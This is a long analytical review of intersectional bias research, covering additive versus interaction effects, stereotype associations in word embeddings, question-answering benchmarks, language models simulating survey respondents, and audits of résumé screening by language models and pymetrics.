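These results count against the idea that disadvantages usually multiply. If King's "multiple jeopardy" is a prediction about measured outcomes, the data on body mass in Spain and mental health in the Netherlands mostly don't support it. For such outcomes, the separate effects of gender, age, income and education predict most of the differences between groups.

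Additive effects are consistent with Crenshaw's account, which includes double discrimination, where two separate harms add. Single-axis analysis is still inadequate when effects are additive, because averages for women or for Black people hide the combined harm to Black women.

A high additive share can coexist with a large surplus for one group. Splitting the variance of IBM's four error rates in the same way, with equal weights, gives an additive share of 91 percent and an interaction share of 9 percent. The interaction shares for Microsoft and Face++ are 16 and 26 percent. IBM's errors were therefore more additive than body mass in Spain, although the product failed darker women nearly twice as often as expected from the sum of the separate effects. The additive share is high because variance shares summarize differences across all the groups, and most of those differences at IBM came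 from two large separate effects. An auditor worried about one group should look at that group's own error rate and its distance from the sum.

Evans and colleagues go further and argue that no result of this kind could disprove intersectionality. They distinguish experiences from outcomes. Black women may face a form of discrimination that nobody else does, and its effect on an outcome such as blood sugar may still equal the sum of two separate effects. A finding of no interaction applies only to one outcome in one sample at one time. They would rather call intersectionality a framework for choosing questions than a testable theory.

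The distinction between experiences and outcomes is sound, but it applies to interactions as well as additive results. If additive results cannot refute the theory because many different processes could produce them, then interactions cannot confirm it for the same reason. The gap at Face++ might come from a badly placed cutoff, too few darker-skinned women in the training photographs, or something closer to what Crenshaw described, and the four error rates are compatible with all three.

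## How language models represent people with more than one identity

Social psychologists studied what people associate with Black women before computer scientists studied such associations in language models. Two hypotheses from psychology shaped much of the work on models: that people overlook members of intersectional groups, and that people hold stereotypes specific to these groups.

### Invisibility and unique stereotypes

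The intersectional invisibility hypothesis, proposed in 2008, holds that people picture a group through a typical member and tend to assume a typical person is male, heterosexual and from the dominant ethnic group. They therefore picture a Black person as a man and a woman as white. Black women fit neither picture, so historians, campaigners and courts tend to leave them out. The hypothesis traces the defaults that Crenshaw found in law and politics to the way people think about groups.

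Experiments partly support the idea of intersectional invisibility. When mostly white US undergraduates categorized pictures and videos of Black and white people, they made errors about the gender of Black women, as the face software in Gender Shades later did. But invisibility seems to depend on which identities a person combines and on who perceives them. *Intersectional invisibility*, by Sternberg, Badea and colleagues, reports three experiments with 397 participants on memory for statements by North African gay men. Participants made more errors when they personally believed that being gay and being North African did not go together.

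*An Intersectional Analysis of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2013), by the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, tested for unique stereotypes by asking students to list attributes of ethnic groups, of men or women, or of combinations such as Black men. Students gave the combined groups some attributes that they gave to neither the ethnic group nor the gender. They also described Middle Eastern women, but not Middle Eastern people in general or Middle Eastern men, as quiet, family oriented and housewives, according to W. W. Norton's textbook section *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*. That example alone would not establish a unique stereotype, since the words might come from a stereotype of all women. The lists also fit the invisibility hypothesis, because descriptions of an ethnic group with no stated gender resembled those of its men more than those of its women.

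The invisibility hypothesis predicts that a language model represents "woman" as closer to white women than to Black women, and "Black" as closer to Black men than to Black women. The unique-stereotypes hypothesis predicts that the model associates Black women with traits it associates with neither women in general nor Black people in general. These associations would be interactions, because adding the two separate stereotypes together would not produce them.

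### Associations in embeddings

The earliest tests looked for these patterns in embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or text, with similar meanings represented by embeddings that are close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

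The Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, turns these similarities into a measure of bias. It adapts a psychological test of how readily people pair concepts. The researcher picks two sets of names, X and Y, such as white and Black names, and two sets of attributes, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each name *w* then receives a score:

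*s*(*w*) = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

A name with an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones scores 0.10. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

*d* = (average score in X − average score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

A positive *d* means the white names lie closer to the pleasant words than the Black names do. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches when all names within each set have identical scores. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researcher reassigns the names to two sets of the same size in many different ways and counts how often the difference is larger than the original.

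Older embeddings, such as GloVe, assign a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 compute a word's numbers anew for each sentence. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, tested both kinds. For the newer models, they put names into sentences with almost no other content, such as "Alice is here", and examined the embeddings of both the name and the whole sentence. Three of their tests used pleasant and unpleasant words to compare white men's names with those of white women, Black men and Black women.

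For sentence embeddings from the smaller version of BERT, the effect size for bias was 0.14 against white women, 0.94 against Black men and 1.48 against Black women. Other models showed a similar ordering. With one exception, every significant effect against Black women was larger than the effects against white women and Black men in the same model and type of embedding. Tan and Celis conclude that Black women face more bias than people who share only their race or only their gender, and that race contributes more to this bias than gender does.

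These results compare the combined effect with each separate effect instead of with their sum, so they do not show an interaction. Effect sizes also don't add well, because each is divided by its own standard deviation. In the smaller GPT-2, the word-level effects against white women and Black men were 1.06 and 1.43. These sum to 2.49, but an effect size cannot exceed 2, so the effect against Black women, which was 1.64, had to fall below the sum. Tan and Celis describe their work on interactions as preliminary.

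Across all their tests of gender, race and other attributes, Tan and Celis found 93 cases with a significant effect in the word embedding, the sentence embedding or both. Only 35 of these showed an effect in both, so an auditor who used just one kind of embedding would have missed many of them.

Lepori (2020) tested invisibility more directly in *Unequal Representations*. Lepori drew ten items for Black women, ten for a comparison group and ten for a concept such as "female", and computed how much the embeddings of every pair of items differed. Lepori then measured how well two simplified patterns fit these differences, using rank correlation averaged over 100 random draws. One pattern groups the items for Black women with those for the concept and separates the comparison group, while the other swaps the two groups.

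| Embedding and concept | Fit with Black women | Fit with comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe names, "female" | 0.091 | 0.669 (white women) |
| GloVe names, "Black" | 0.174 | 0.298 (Black men) |
| BERT sentences, "female" | 0.050 | 0.110 (white women) |
| BERT sentences, "Black" | 0.253 | 0.289 (Black men) |

All four comparisons match the invisibility hypothesis's prediction that "female" is implicitly white and "Black" is implicitly male. BERT also placed female words closer to Black men's names (0.323) than to Black women's (0.116), whereas for white names it placed them closer to women's (0.373) than to men's (0.020). Lepori concluded that BERT's embeddings of Black women's names carried too little information to use in the other tests.

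The evidence is strongest for GloVe's concept of "female", where the gap is very large. The two gaps for BERT sentences are small. Lepori reports that all the differences are significant at the 0.001 level, but the 100 draws reuse the same short word lists. For "Black" in GloVe, each draw takes ten words from a list of twelve that includes ten country names. The significance test therefore shows that the result is stable for these words, but other words might give a different result. Lepori also acknowledges that people's names signal social class as well as race.

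Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan searched for unique stereotypes in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020). Their method finds attributes that lie close to the names of an intersectional group, then discards those that the embeddings also associate with a parent group. They checked the results against attributes from Ghavami and Peplau's study and reported unique associations for Black women and Mexican American women. Together with Lepori's results, this suggests that embeddings from that period absorbed both patterns from human writing. These findings do not establish how a model treats people, since a biased association may not change its answers.

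### Stereotypes and personas in recent models

Studies of recent models tend to examine their answers instead. A common tool is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one, a Black man and a white woman approach the narrator, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version adds no information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy pot.

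In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb put 8,112 BBQ questions to six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. On ambiguous questions about race and gender, five models correctly declined to choose a person at least 99 percent of the time. The sixth, a small Llama 3 model, did so 24 percent of the time. The same five models declined less often on questions about race and social class, at 82 to 91 percent.

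Class stereotypes also affected answers when the text contained the information needed to answer the question. On questions combining race and class, all six models were 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered 80 percent of the stereotype-matching questions correctly and 67 percent of the others.

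The results for race and gender are harder to interpret. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every answer naming a person matches the stereotype, five models scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Boufaied and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency to stereotype. But GPT-4o scored 0.98 while answering 91 percent of the questions correctly, which is possible only if nearly all the correct answers matched the stereotype. An unbiased model would then have scored about as high. The published table also lists identical values for this score and for accuracy on questions that contradict the stereotype in all six rows. The two should rarely coincide, so one column may be a copying error.

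The design also limits what the results can show about interactions, because the researchers kept only questions in which the two people differ in both attributes, such as a Latino taxi driver and a white dentist. If a model wrongly accuses the taxi driver of theft, the cause could be ethnicity, class or their combination. The excluded questions, in which the two people differ in only one attribute, would have helped to measure each attribute's separate effect.

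Another approach is to give the model itself an identity. *Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions such as what makes someone suitable for a leadership role, first without a persona and then as each of six characters, including a Black woman with a disability in corporate America and a young male gamer. It scored stereotyping in the answers using embeddings from an older model, RoBERTa, and used a sensitivity index to measure how much the personas changed those scores. The index reached 0.163 for GPT-4o and 0.093 for Gemma-3n, a small Google model.

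The results suggest that a test without personas can miss some of a model's bias. They provide little evidence about intersectionality in particular, because the test had no character who was only Black, only a woman or only disabled to compare with the character who combined these identities. Arimanda and colleagues call their set of 260 sentences a proof of concept, and RoBERTa's own biases may have affected the scores.

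To find out whether a model combines identities, a researcher needs its answers for each identity alone and for the two together. Answers from real people with those identities also help. A much larger study from August 2026 includes both the model answers and the human ones.

### Simulated survey respondents

A single wave of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's large US survey panel, may include only about thirty Black Republicans. Some social scientists have proposed using a language model to simulate the answers of a thousand instead. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models can do this, using questions and responses from 15 waves between 2017 and 2021.

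For each question, the researchers told a model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with a given profile among the answer options. A profile consisted of one, two or three attributes drawn from age, gender, race, income, education, religion and political party. If at least 20 real people fit the profile, the researchers compared the model's distribution with their answers. Eight models produced about 21 million simulated distributions. The researchers ran the newest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on two of the 15 waves.

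The analysis depends on difference vectors, which record how a group's answers differ from those of the whole population. One question was about how much people worried about paying their bills.

| Share choosing each answer | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Difference | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.19 |

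The paper gives the last two differences as +0.02 and +0.20, probably because they were calculated from unrounded shares. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.22, so 22 percent of the high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

GPT-4o-mini shifted its answers for high earners in roughly the right direction but much too far, with a total difference of 0.55 instead of 0.22. On a question about job worries, its answers for Hispanic respondents were identical to those for the average American, although the real difference was 0.23. Models also misrepresented which attributes matter. Religion separated real respondents most on the majority of topics, while GPT-4o-mini's answers varied most by political party on 12 of the 15.

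Difference vectors make an additive expectation easy to calculate. Suppose members of a religious group differ from the population by +0.10, −0.02 and −0.08 on the question about bills. Adding these numbers to those for high earners gives −0.12, +0.01 and +0.11. The expected answers of high earners in that religious group are therefore 0.22, 0.41 and 0.37.

### One identity or two

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used each model's errors to work out which identities affected its answers. They calculated an error vector by subtracting the real distribution of answers from the simulated one. If a model distorts the views of Black people in one way and those of Republicans in another, both distortions should appear when it simulates Black Republicans. If only one appears, the other identity probably had little effect.

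An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose that a model overstates "a lot" for Black respondents, with errors of +0.10, −0.10 and 0, and overstates "not at all" for Republicans, with errors of 0, −0.10 and +0.10. These two sets of errors add up to +0.10, −0.20 and +0.10. If the model's errors for Black Republicans are +0.02, −0.10 and +0.08, their cosine similarity is 0.94 to the sum and 0.98 to the errors for Republicans, so the errors for Republicans alone are the closer match.

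The researchers compared the better single identity with the sum for every pair of identities and every question. The single identity did better in 78.4 percent of cases for GPT-4o-mini and in 75.3 to 81.2 percent for the other seven models. The figure was 79.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so the newest models were no better at combining identities than the small ones.

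These percentages are hard to judge without a benchmark. The sum competes against whichever of two single identities fits better, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so a single identity will sometimes win by luck. To find out how often, Rennard and Xypolopoulos constructed artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and added random variation taken from repeated runs. When they built the cases so that the two errors truly added, a single identity still won 40.3 percent of the time. When only one identity mattered, it won 84.3 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's result therefore lies 87 percent of the way from perfect addition to complete reliance on one identity:

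(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

With benchmarks that used each model's own random variation, the eight models ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

The models also misjudge the average American, and this error is part of every error vector, so the sum of two vectors counts it twice. Subtracting the extra copy lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure from 78.4 to 73.6 percent, but the benchmarks also fell, and the eight models still ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

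In the clearest comparison, which does not use errors, the researchers tested whether the difference vector for a pair of identities was more similar to the sum of the two separate vectors or to one of them. Among real respondents, the sum was the closer match in 44.4 percent of cases. Random sampling would limit even a perfectly additive population to 49.3 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum was the closer match in only 9.3 percent of the same cases, against a limit of 29.7 percent. Real people therefore reached 90 percent of their limit, compared with 31 percent for the model.

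Rennard and Xypolopoulos also estimated how much weight each identity carried. For real respondents, both weights were typically 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. For the models, the two weights typically summed to about 1, and the larger one made up 88 percent of the total. They describe this as a fixed "identity budget".

The total of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' weights come from error vectors. If most of the error is a misjudgment of the average American that both vectors share, the weights will sum to about 1 even when a model combines both identities perfectly. The uneven split is more informative because it persisted, at 82 percent, when the two error vectors had little in common.

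The problem persisted across different prompts and methods. Whether models played one person at a time or were tested by reading the probabilities they assigned to each answer, a single identity won between 75.3 and 83.4 percent of the contests in every combination of model and method. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities changed its rate from 79.4 to 79.5 percent, and asking it to reason step by step gave 79.0 percent. The same instructions made Claude Haiku 4.5's answers more one-sided, raising its rate from 79.7 to 83.1 and 85.5 percent, respectively. Reversing the order of the identities had little effect.

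With three identities, the sum of the errors for all three fit best in only 7.8 to 10.0 percent of cases. That figure would have been 67.2 percent for a perfectly additive model and 6.6 percent for one that relied on a single identity. The errors for two of the three identities fit best in 52 to 66 percent of cases, and those for one identity fit best in about a third. Adding a third identity to the prompt therefore changed the simulated answers very little.

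### The identities that disappear

An efficient model that could represent only one identity would keep the one that matters more for the question. The models kept that identity in 53.3 to 57.9 percent of cases, compared with 50.4 to 52.2 percent expected by chance. Most of this small difference came from political party.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that language models underweighted race and religion most. They compared how often an attribute prevailed in a model's answers with how often it made the larger difference among real respondents. Pooled over the five models with full coverage, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points less often than it did among respondents and religion 5.0 points less often, while gender prevailed 12.5 points more often. The models underweighted race on all 15 topics, including a wave of questions about racial issues.

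These averages combine opposite results for different groups. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, race prevailed too rarely for Black and Asian respondents (by about 19 points) and Hispanic respondents (by 22 points), but too often for white respondents (by 16 points). Religious identity prevailed too rarely for atheists (by 21 points) and Jewish respondents (by 23 points), but had somewhat too much influence for Protestants and Catholics.

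In at least two open models, most of the shortfall comes from the initial training on text, rather than from later training that teaches chatbots to avoid generalizing about race and religion. The researchers compared each model before and after the later training stages, which make a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shortfall for race was already 10.8 points before those stages and changed by only 0.6 points. Mistral 7B gave a similar result.

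The disappearance of minority identities resembles intersectional invisibility, but only partly fits the hypothesis. After correction for sampling noise, rare combinations of identities were no harder for models to simulate than common ones, and if anything slightly easier. Raw errors were highest for Black Republicans and Republican atheists, but few real respondents fit these profiles, so the survey figures used for comparison were unreliable. For Republican atheists, sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of the 0.277 total error. In the memory experiments by Sternberg and colleagues, by contrast, errors increased when two identities seemed incongruous.

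### Real opinions are nearly additive

Among the study's real respondents, adding the difference vectors for two identities predicted the direction of an intersectional group's opinions almost as well as sampling noise allowed, and also predicted how far those opinions lay from the population's. On average, the groups' opinions were very slightly closer to the population's than the sum predicted, so there was no sign that combining identities generally moves opinions further away than the sum does.

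Groups became more distinctive with each added identity. After correction for noise, their average squared distance from the population was 0.0082 for one identity, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, which is about 2.5 times the figure for one. The separate effects of each identity, added together, can produce this increase without any interaction between them. If three identities moved opinion by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the squared distance would triple. It would grow less if some of them moved opinion in opposite directions.

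This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a group's opinions can never be predicted from its members' separate identities. The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about error rates, but it probably matters less here because opinions typically shifted by 4 to 9 percentage points. For changes that small, adding percentages and multiplying odds usually give similar predictions.

But the finding is an average over hundreds of thousands of combinations of group and question, so it could hide a few large departures from the sum. It also does not conflict with Ghavami and Peplau's results, because they studied what other people believe about a group, while Pew asked the group's members for their own opinions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add that group averages can be nearly additive even when interactions help to predict what individuals will do, and that their test neither captures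 nor contradicts Crenshaw's account of structures and experiences.

The result for models and the findings of the earlier audit by Rahul and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The audit found that most apparent interactions in language models' answers about invented Indian people were sums of separate effects. Mentioning other attributes might greatly weaken the influence of race, for instance, compared with a prompt that mentions race alone. The weakened effects of race and the other attributes could still add up across detailed profiles, which is what the audit tested.

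### Models as stand-ins for small groups

Simulated respondents are most appealing for small groups, where surveys have the least data. Those are also the groups for which a model has to combine identities. A researcher who asks a model to simulate a thousand Black Republicans may receive answers shaped almost entirely by "Republican", with no sign in the output that race had little effect. The large sample would make the result look more precise than a survey of thirty real Black Republicans, even though it contains less information about them.

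At present, inaccuracy comes mainly from how models represent single identities, rather than from a failure to combine them. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.212 for one identity, 0.238 for two and 0.269 for three. Adding up the model's own single-identity answers raised the error for two identities to 0.247, while adding up the real single-identity answers reduced it to 0.062.

That last figure makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the same respondents appear in the groups being added and in the combined group. When the researchers split the respondents into separate halves, the error was 0.106, still below the average difference of 0.134 between two random halves of the same real group. Anyone who already has survey results for each identity can therefore estimate results for many small groups by addition, without a language model. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend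 multilevel regression and post-stratification, an established statistical method that estimates results for small groups using data from larger ones.

GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38 percent smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but a single identity dominated the simulated answers about as often. If this continues, simulated answers will become more accurate overall while race and religion still have too little influence when combined with other identities, which might make the distortion harder to notice.

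The study covers only US surveys in English with fixed answer options, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not register their analysis in advance. The prompts did not specify a year, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion since the surveys. The prompts also described people only by demographic labels. Adding interviews or detailed life stories might help a model combine identities better, although giving it more careful instructions did not.

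The effect was equally strong regardless of how accurate the models' single-identity answers were. This is evidence against the explanation that the models had simply memorized published results for single identities, which would make the effect strongest where those answers were most accurate. It is unclear whether a missing identity never enters a model's internal representation or is there but has little influence on the answer. Experiments that steer a model along an internal direction for race or gender could help distinguish these possibilities.

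## Race and gender together in automated hiring

The simplest prediction about people with several disadvantaged identities is that each additional identity makes their treatment worse. If so, a hiring model should treat Black women worse than both Black men and white women. The alternative is that the pattern depends on the setting, so that Black women do worst in one task and Black men in another. Hiring is a good place to compare the two predictions because researchers have run the same kind of experiment on human employers for decades and can now run it on software.

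In a résumé audit, researchers attach different names to identical qualifications, choosing names that readers associate with a particular race and gender, such as Darius Jackson or Claire Haas. Some audits instead assign qualifications at random across a very large sample, which makes the groups' qualifications equal on average. Either way, a consistent difference in scores, interviews or callbacks must come from the names, although names can also suggest other traits, such as social class.

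### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, audited three embedding models built on the open model Mistral 7B. The models turned 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions into embeddings, and a résumé ranked higher the closer its embedding was to that of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each job, they took the top 10 percent of résumés and checked whether the groups being compared appeared in equal numbers. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each model in each of nine occupations, which ranged from chief executive to secondary school teacher.

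| Comparison (percent of tests) | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men and white women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White women and Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White men and Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |

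The later rows suggest that Black men fared worst. The models never favored their names over white men's, and favored Black women's names over theirs in two-thirds of the tests. Someone who saw only the first two rows, where the models favored white names and men's names, would probably guess that Black women fared worst.

The overall preference for men is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table, because women did at least as well as men within each race. Each comparison uses the top 10 percent of a different pool, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

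Wilson and Caliskan conclude that adding the race and gender biases together does not explain the results for the four groups. They did not compare Black women with white men, so they could not test whether the gap between those groups equals the sum of the two biases. Race made a significant difference more often among men than among women, which suggests an interaction, but the number of significant tests doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Wilson and Caliskan also note that the overall race result is closer to the result for men than to the result for women. This fits the invisibility hypothesis, in which the default Black person is a man.

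### Scoring 361,000 résumés

For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn work experience, education and skills. They had each language model rate the résumés directly from 0 to 100, instead of using similarity scores. All five models covered in their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gave women higher scores than men, and most scored Black men below white men.

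GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men with similar résumés, white women 0.223 points higher, and Black men 0.303 points lower. If the separate effects of gender and race were simply added, Black women would be expected to score 0.080 points below white men (0.223 − 0.303). Their actual score was 0.459 points above that expectation, so the interaction was larger than either separate effect and favored them.

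Being Black therefore lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156. In the 2024 preprint by An, Huang and colleagues, which covers only GPT-3.5, the overall gap between Black and white candidates is 0.074 points, almost exactly the average of those two effects, so an auditor who checked race alone would have found almost no difference.

GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so even an average loss of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that 6 résumés in 100 dropped by five points, and some of those would fall below an employer's cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35 percent of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely.

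### Newer models

Some later audits found no general penalty for Black candidates. According to Legal Insurrection's *New Research* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks reported in 2025 that language models consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent. According to the same post, a résumé had a 25 to 50 percent better chance under the name Tamika Williams, for a Black woman, than under Todd Baker, for a white man. That comparison changes race and gender at once, so it can't show whether the two preferences add up or interact. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes a similar result from Prasanna Tambe's research, in which models rated women and people of color more favorably on otherwise identical application materials.

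The direction of the race gap appears to have changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had fourteen models judge pairs of résumés with white and Black names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, called back only one candidate in 5.8 percent of pairs. It chose the candidate with the white name 953 times and the one with the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Every model released from July 2024 onward showed either no clear gap or a gap in favor of Black names. The significant gaps in favor of Black names ranged from 0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini to 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points could easily be chance.

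These figures compare all Black names with all white names. A race gap near zero can hide a penalty for Black men and a bonus for Black women, as GPT-3.5's scores in the audit by An and colleagues show. The five models in that audit all first came out before July 2024, so its results don't show whether newer models still give Black men lower scores.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favored women and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. It links this pattern to alignment, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Alignment moved the models' internal representation of disability toward lower odds of hiring, and those of race and gender toward higher odds. If that is right, counting a candidate's disadvantaged identities would not reliably predict their chances, even before considering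 how identities combine, because some raise those chances and others lower them.

The finding also contrasts with the evidence on simulated survey answers, where the weak influence of race came mostly from the initial training on text. However, that evidence is about how much race affects a simulated opinion, whereas this finding is about whether race helps or hurts a job candidate.

A hiring tool can show only a small gap between groups and still be bad at assessing candidates. A tool that scored applicants at random would show no consistent preference for any group, but it would be useless for choosing employees. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recommends auditing hiring tools for competence as well as demographic bias.

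### Why the audits disagree

The audits usually differ in their models, tasks, prompts and names all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference produced a particular result. The best evidence is for the effect of names, because Wilson and Caliskan changed the names and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

The main tests used white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations in the US. When the white and Black names were roughly equal in frequency, the result reversed, and the models favored Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

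Both results can be useful. Applicants' names aren't equally common, so a model that favors familiar names will hurt many Black applicants, whatever the reason it favors them. But the reversal suggests that much of the 85 percent figure reflects familiarity, and a developer would need to know that to fix the model. The frequency counts are also rough, since the names include Kenya, May and Virginia, which in most texts probably refer to a country, a month and a state.

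Wilson and Caliskan repeated only the single-category comparisons with the new names, so the finding that Black men were never favored over white men may also depend partly on how common the names were. Name frequency is less likely to explain the finding that Black women were usually favored over Black men, because those two sets of names were about equally common from the start.

When a résumé contained only a name and a job title, the models favored Black names in 33.3 percent of tests, up from 8.6 percent, and also favored women more often. A name makes up a larger part of a short document, so it can change the embedding more.

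The prompt made less difference in the one case where researchers varied it. An and colleagues added a full job advertisement to GPT-3.5's instructions, with and without an equal-opportunity statement, and the pattern stayed the same. Prompting could still have larger effects in other models.

Two of the audits used GPT-3.5, so comparing them gives a rough check on how much the results depend on factors other than the model. With a cutoff of 80, the results from An and colleagues imply that white candidates passed about half a percentage point more often than Black candidates, if each group has equal numbers of men and women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a gap of 2.12 points in the same direction, about four times as large. A single audit is therefore weak evidence of how large a model's bias will be in a different hiring process.

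### How employers responded to the same kind of test

The models' preferences would be easier to judge if compared with people's. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) provides a large comparison, although its data predate current language models. In 2016 and 2017, the researchers sent 36,880 applications from invented college graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements, four to each. They randomly assigned the applicants' names and qualifications and recorded who heard back.

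White men received callbacks about 15 percent of the time. The table shows the difference between each other group's callback rate and that of white men, in percentage points. It also shows the difference expected for Black women based on the separate effects of race and gender.

| Type of job | White women | Black men | Black women, expected | Black women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 |
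| Management | −3.3 | −5.1 | −8.4 | −4.6 |
| Business and finance | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Sales | −0.9 | −2.3 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Office and administration | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Across all jobs, Black men had the largest gap, and Black women did better than the sum of the separate race and gender effects predicts. The exception is office work, where Black women had the largest gap and did worse than that sum predicts. These interactions are uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts none of them more than about two standard errors from zero, and the one for office work less than one. The gaps for Black men and Black women across all jobs are much better established.

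Each group had only two names, so an employer's reaction to one name could sway the results. Earlier surveys found that people recognize Kiara and Jasmin, the first names of the Black women, as Black less reliably than some other names. Braun and colleagues paired them with the surnames Banks and Booker to signal race more clearly. If some employers still did not recognize the names as Black, the true penalty for Black women would be larger than the measured one.

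Hispanic men and women had no significant gap in callbacks overall, but in management the callback rate for Hispanic men was 4.0 percentage points lower than for white men.

Braun and colleagues argue that discrimination is greater where employers rely on subjective judgment and smaller where they can check applicants against clear criteria. They tested this with randomly assigned credentials. In jobs with clearer criteria, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs that depend more on judgment. The same applicant can therefore be treated quite differently depending on the job, and counting the applicant's identities cannot predict that difference.

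VoxDev's summary describes the models' biases as markedly different from those of people, which is true for gender, since GPT-3.5 favored women and these employers did not. However, the models' bias regarding Black men was similar to the employers' bias.

### Four million real applications

Résumé audits measure the response to an applicant's name, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines software that did not use names. It covers about 4.2 million applications, submitted by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games from the vendor pymetrics, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in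 its database, though some positions shared a model. The models recommended 58 percent of applicants on average, and employers typically rejected the rest.

US regulators find adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With all positions combined, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, so pymetrics passes this test.

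When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.6 percent of positions, which received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black people. The average did not show this because it combined those positions with others where Black applicants did well. An auditor who merges a vendor's data across employers, as official guidance for New York City's hiring law seems to allow, would miss these disparities.

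The main results concern race, but an appendix examines race and gender together.

| Group | Recommended (percent) | Applications to positions with adverse impact on the group (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1 | 0.6 |
| Black applicants | 52.5 | 25.9 |
| White men | 58.3 | 0.9 |
| White women | 58.2 | 0.7 |
| Black men | 52.0 | 35.4 |
| Black women | 53.0 | 43.8 |

Nearly every position would have passed a check on gender alone, yet almost 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This masking occurred in software used in real hiring to select which applications a person would read.

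Black women's share is higher than Black men's because the positions with adverse impact on Black women received more of their applications. The higher share does not mean that the models generally treated Black women worse. Their overall recommendation rate was one point higher than Black men's, and they faced adverse impact at fewer positions (56, against 71 for Black men). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities resemble those for each racial group regardless of gender.

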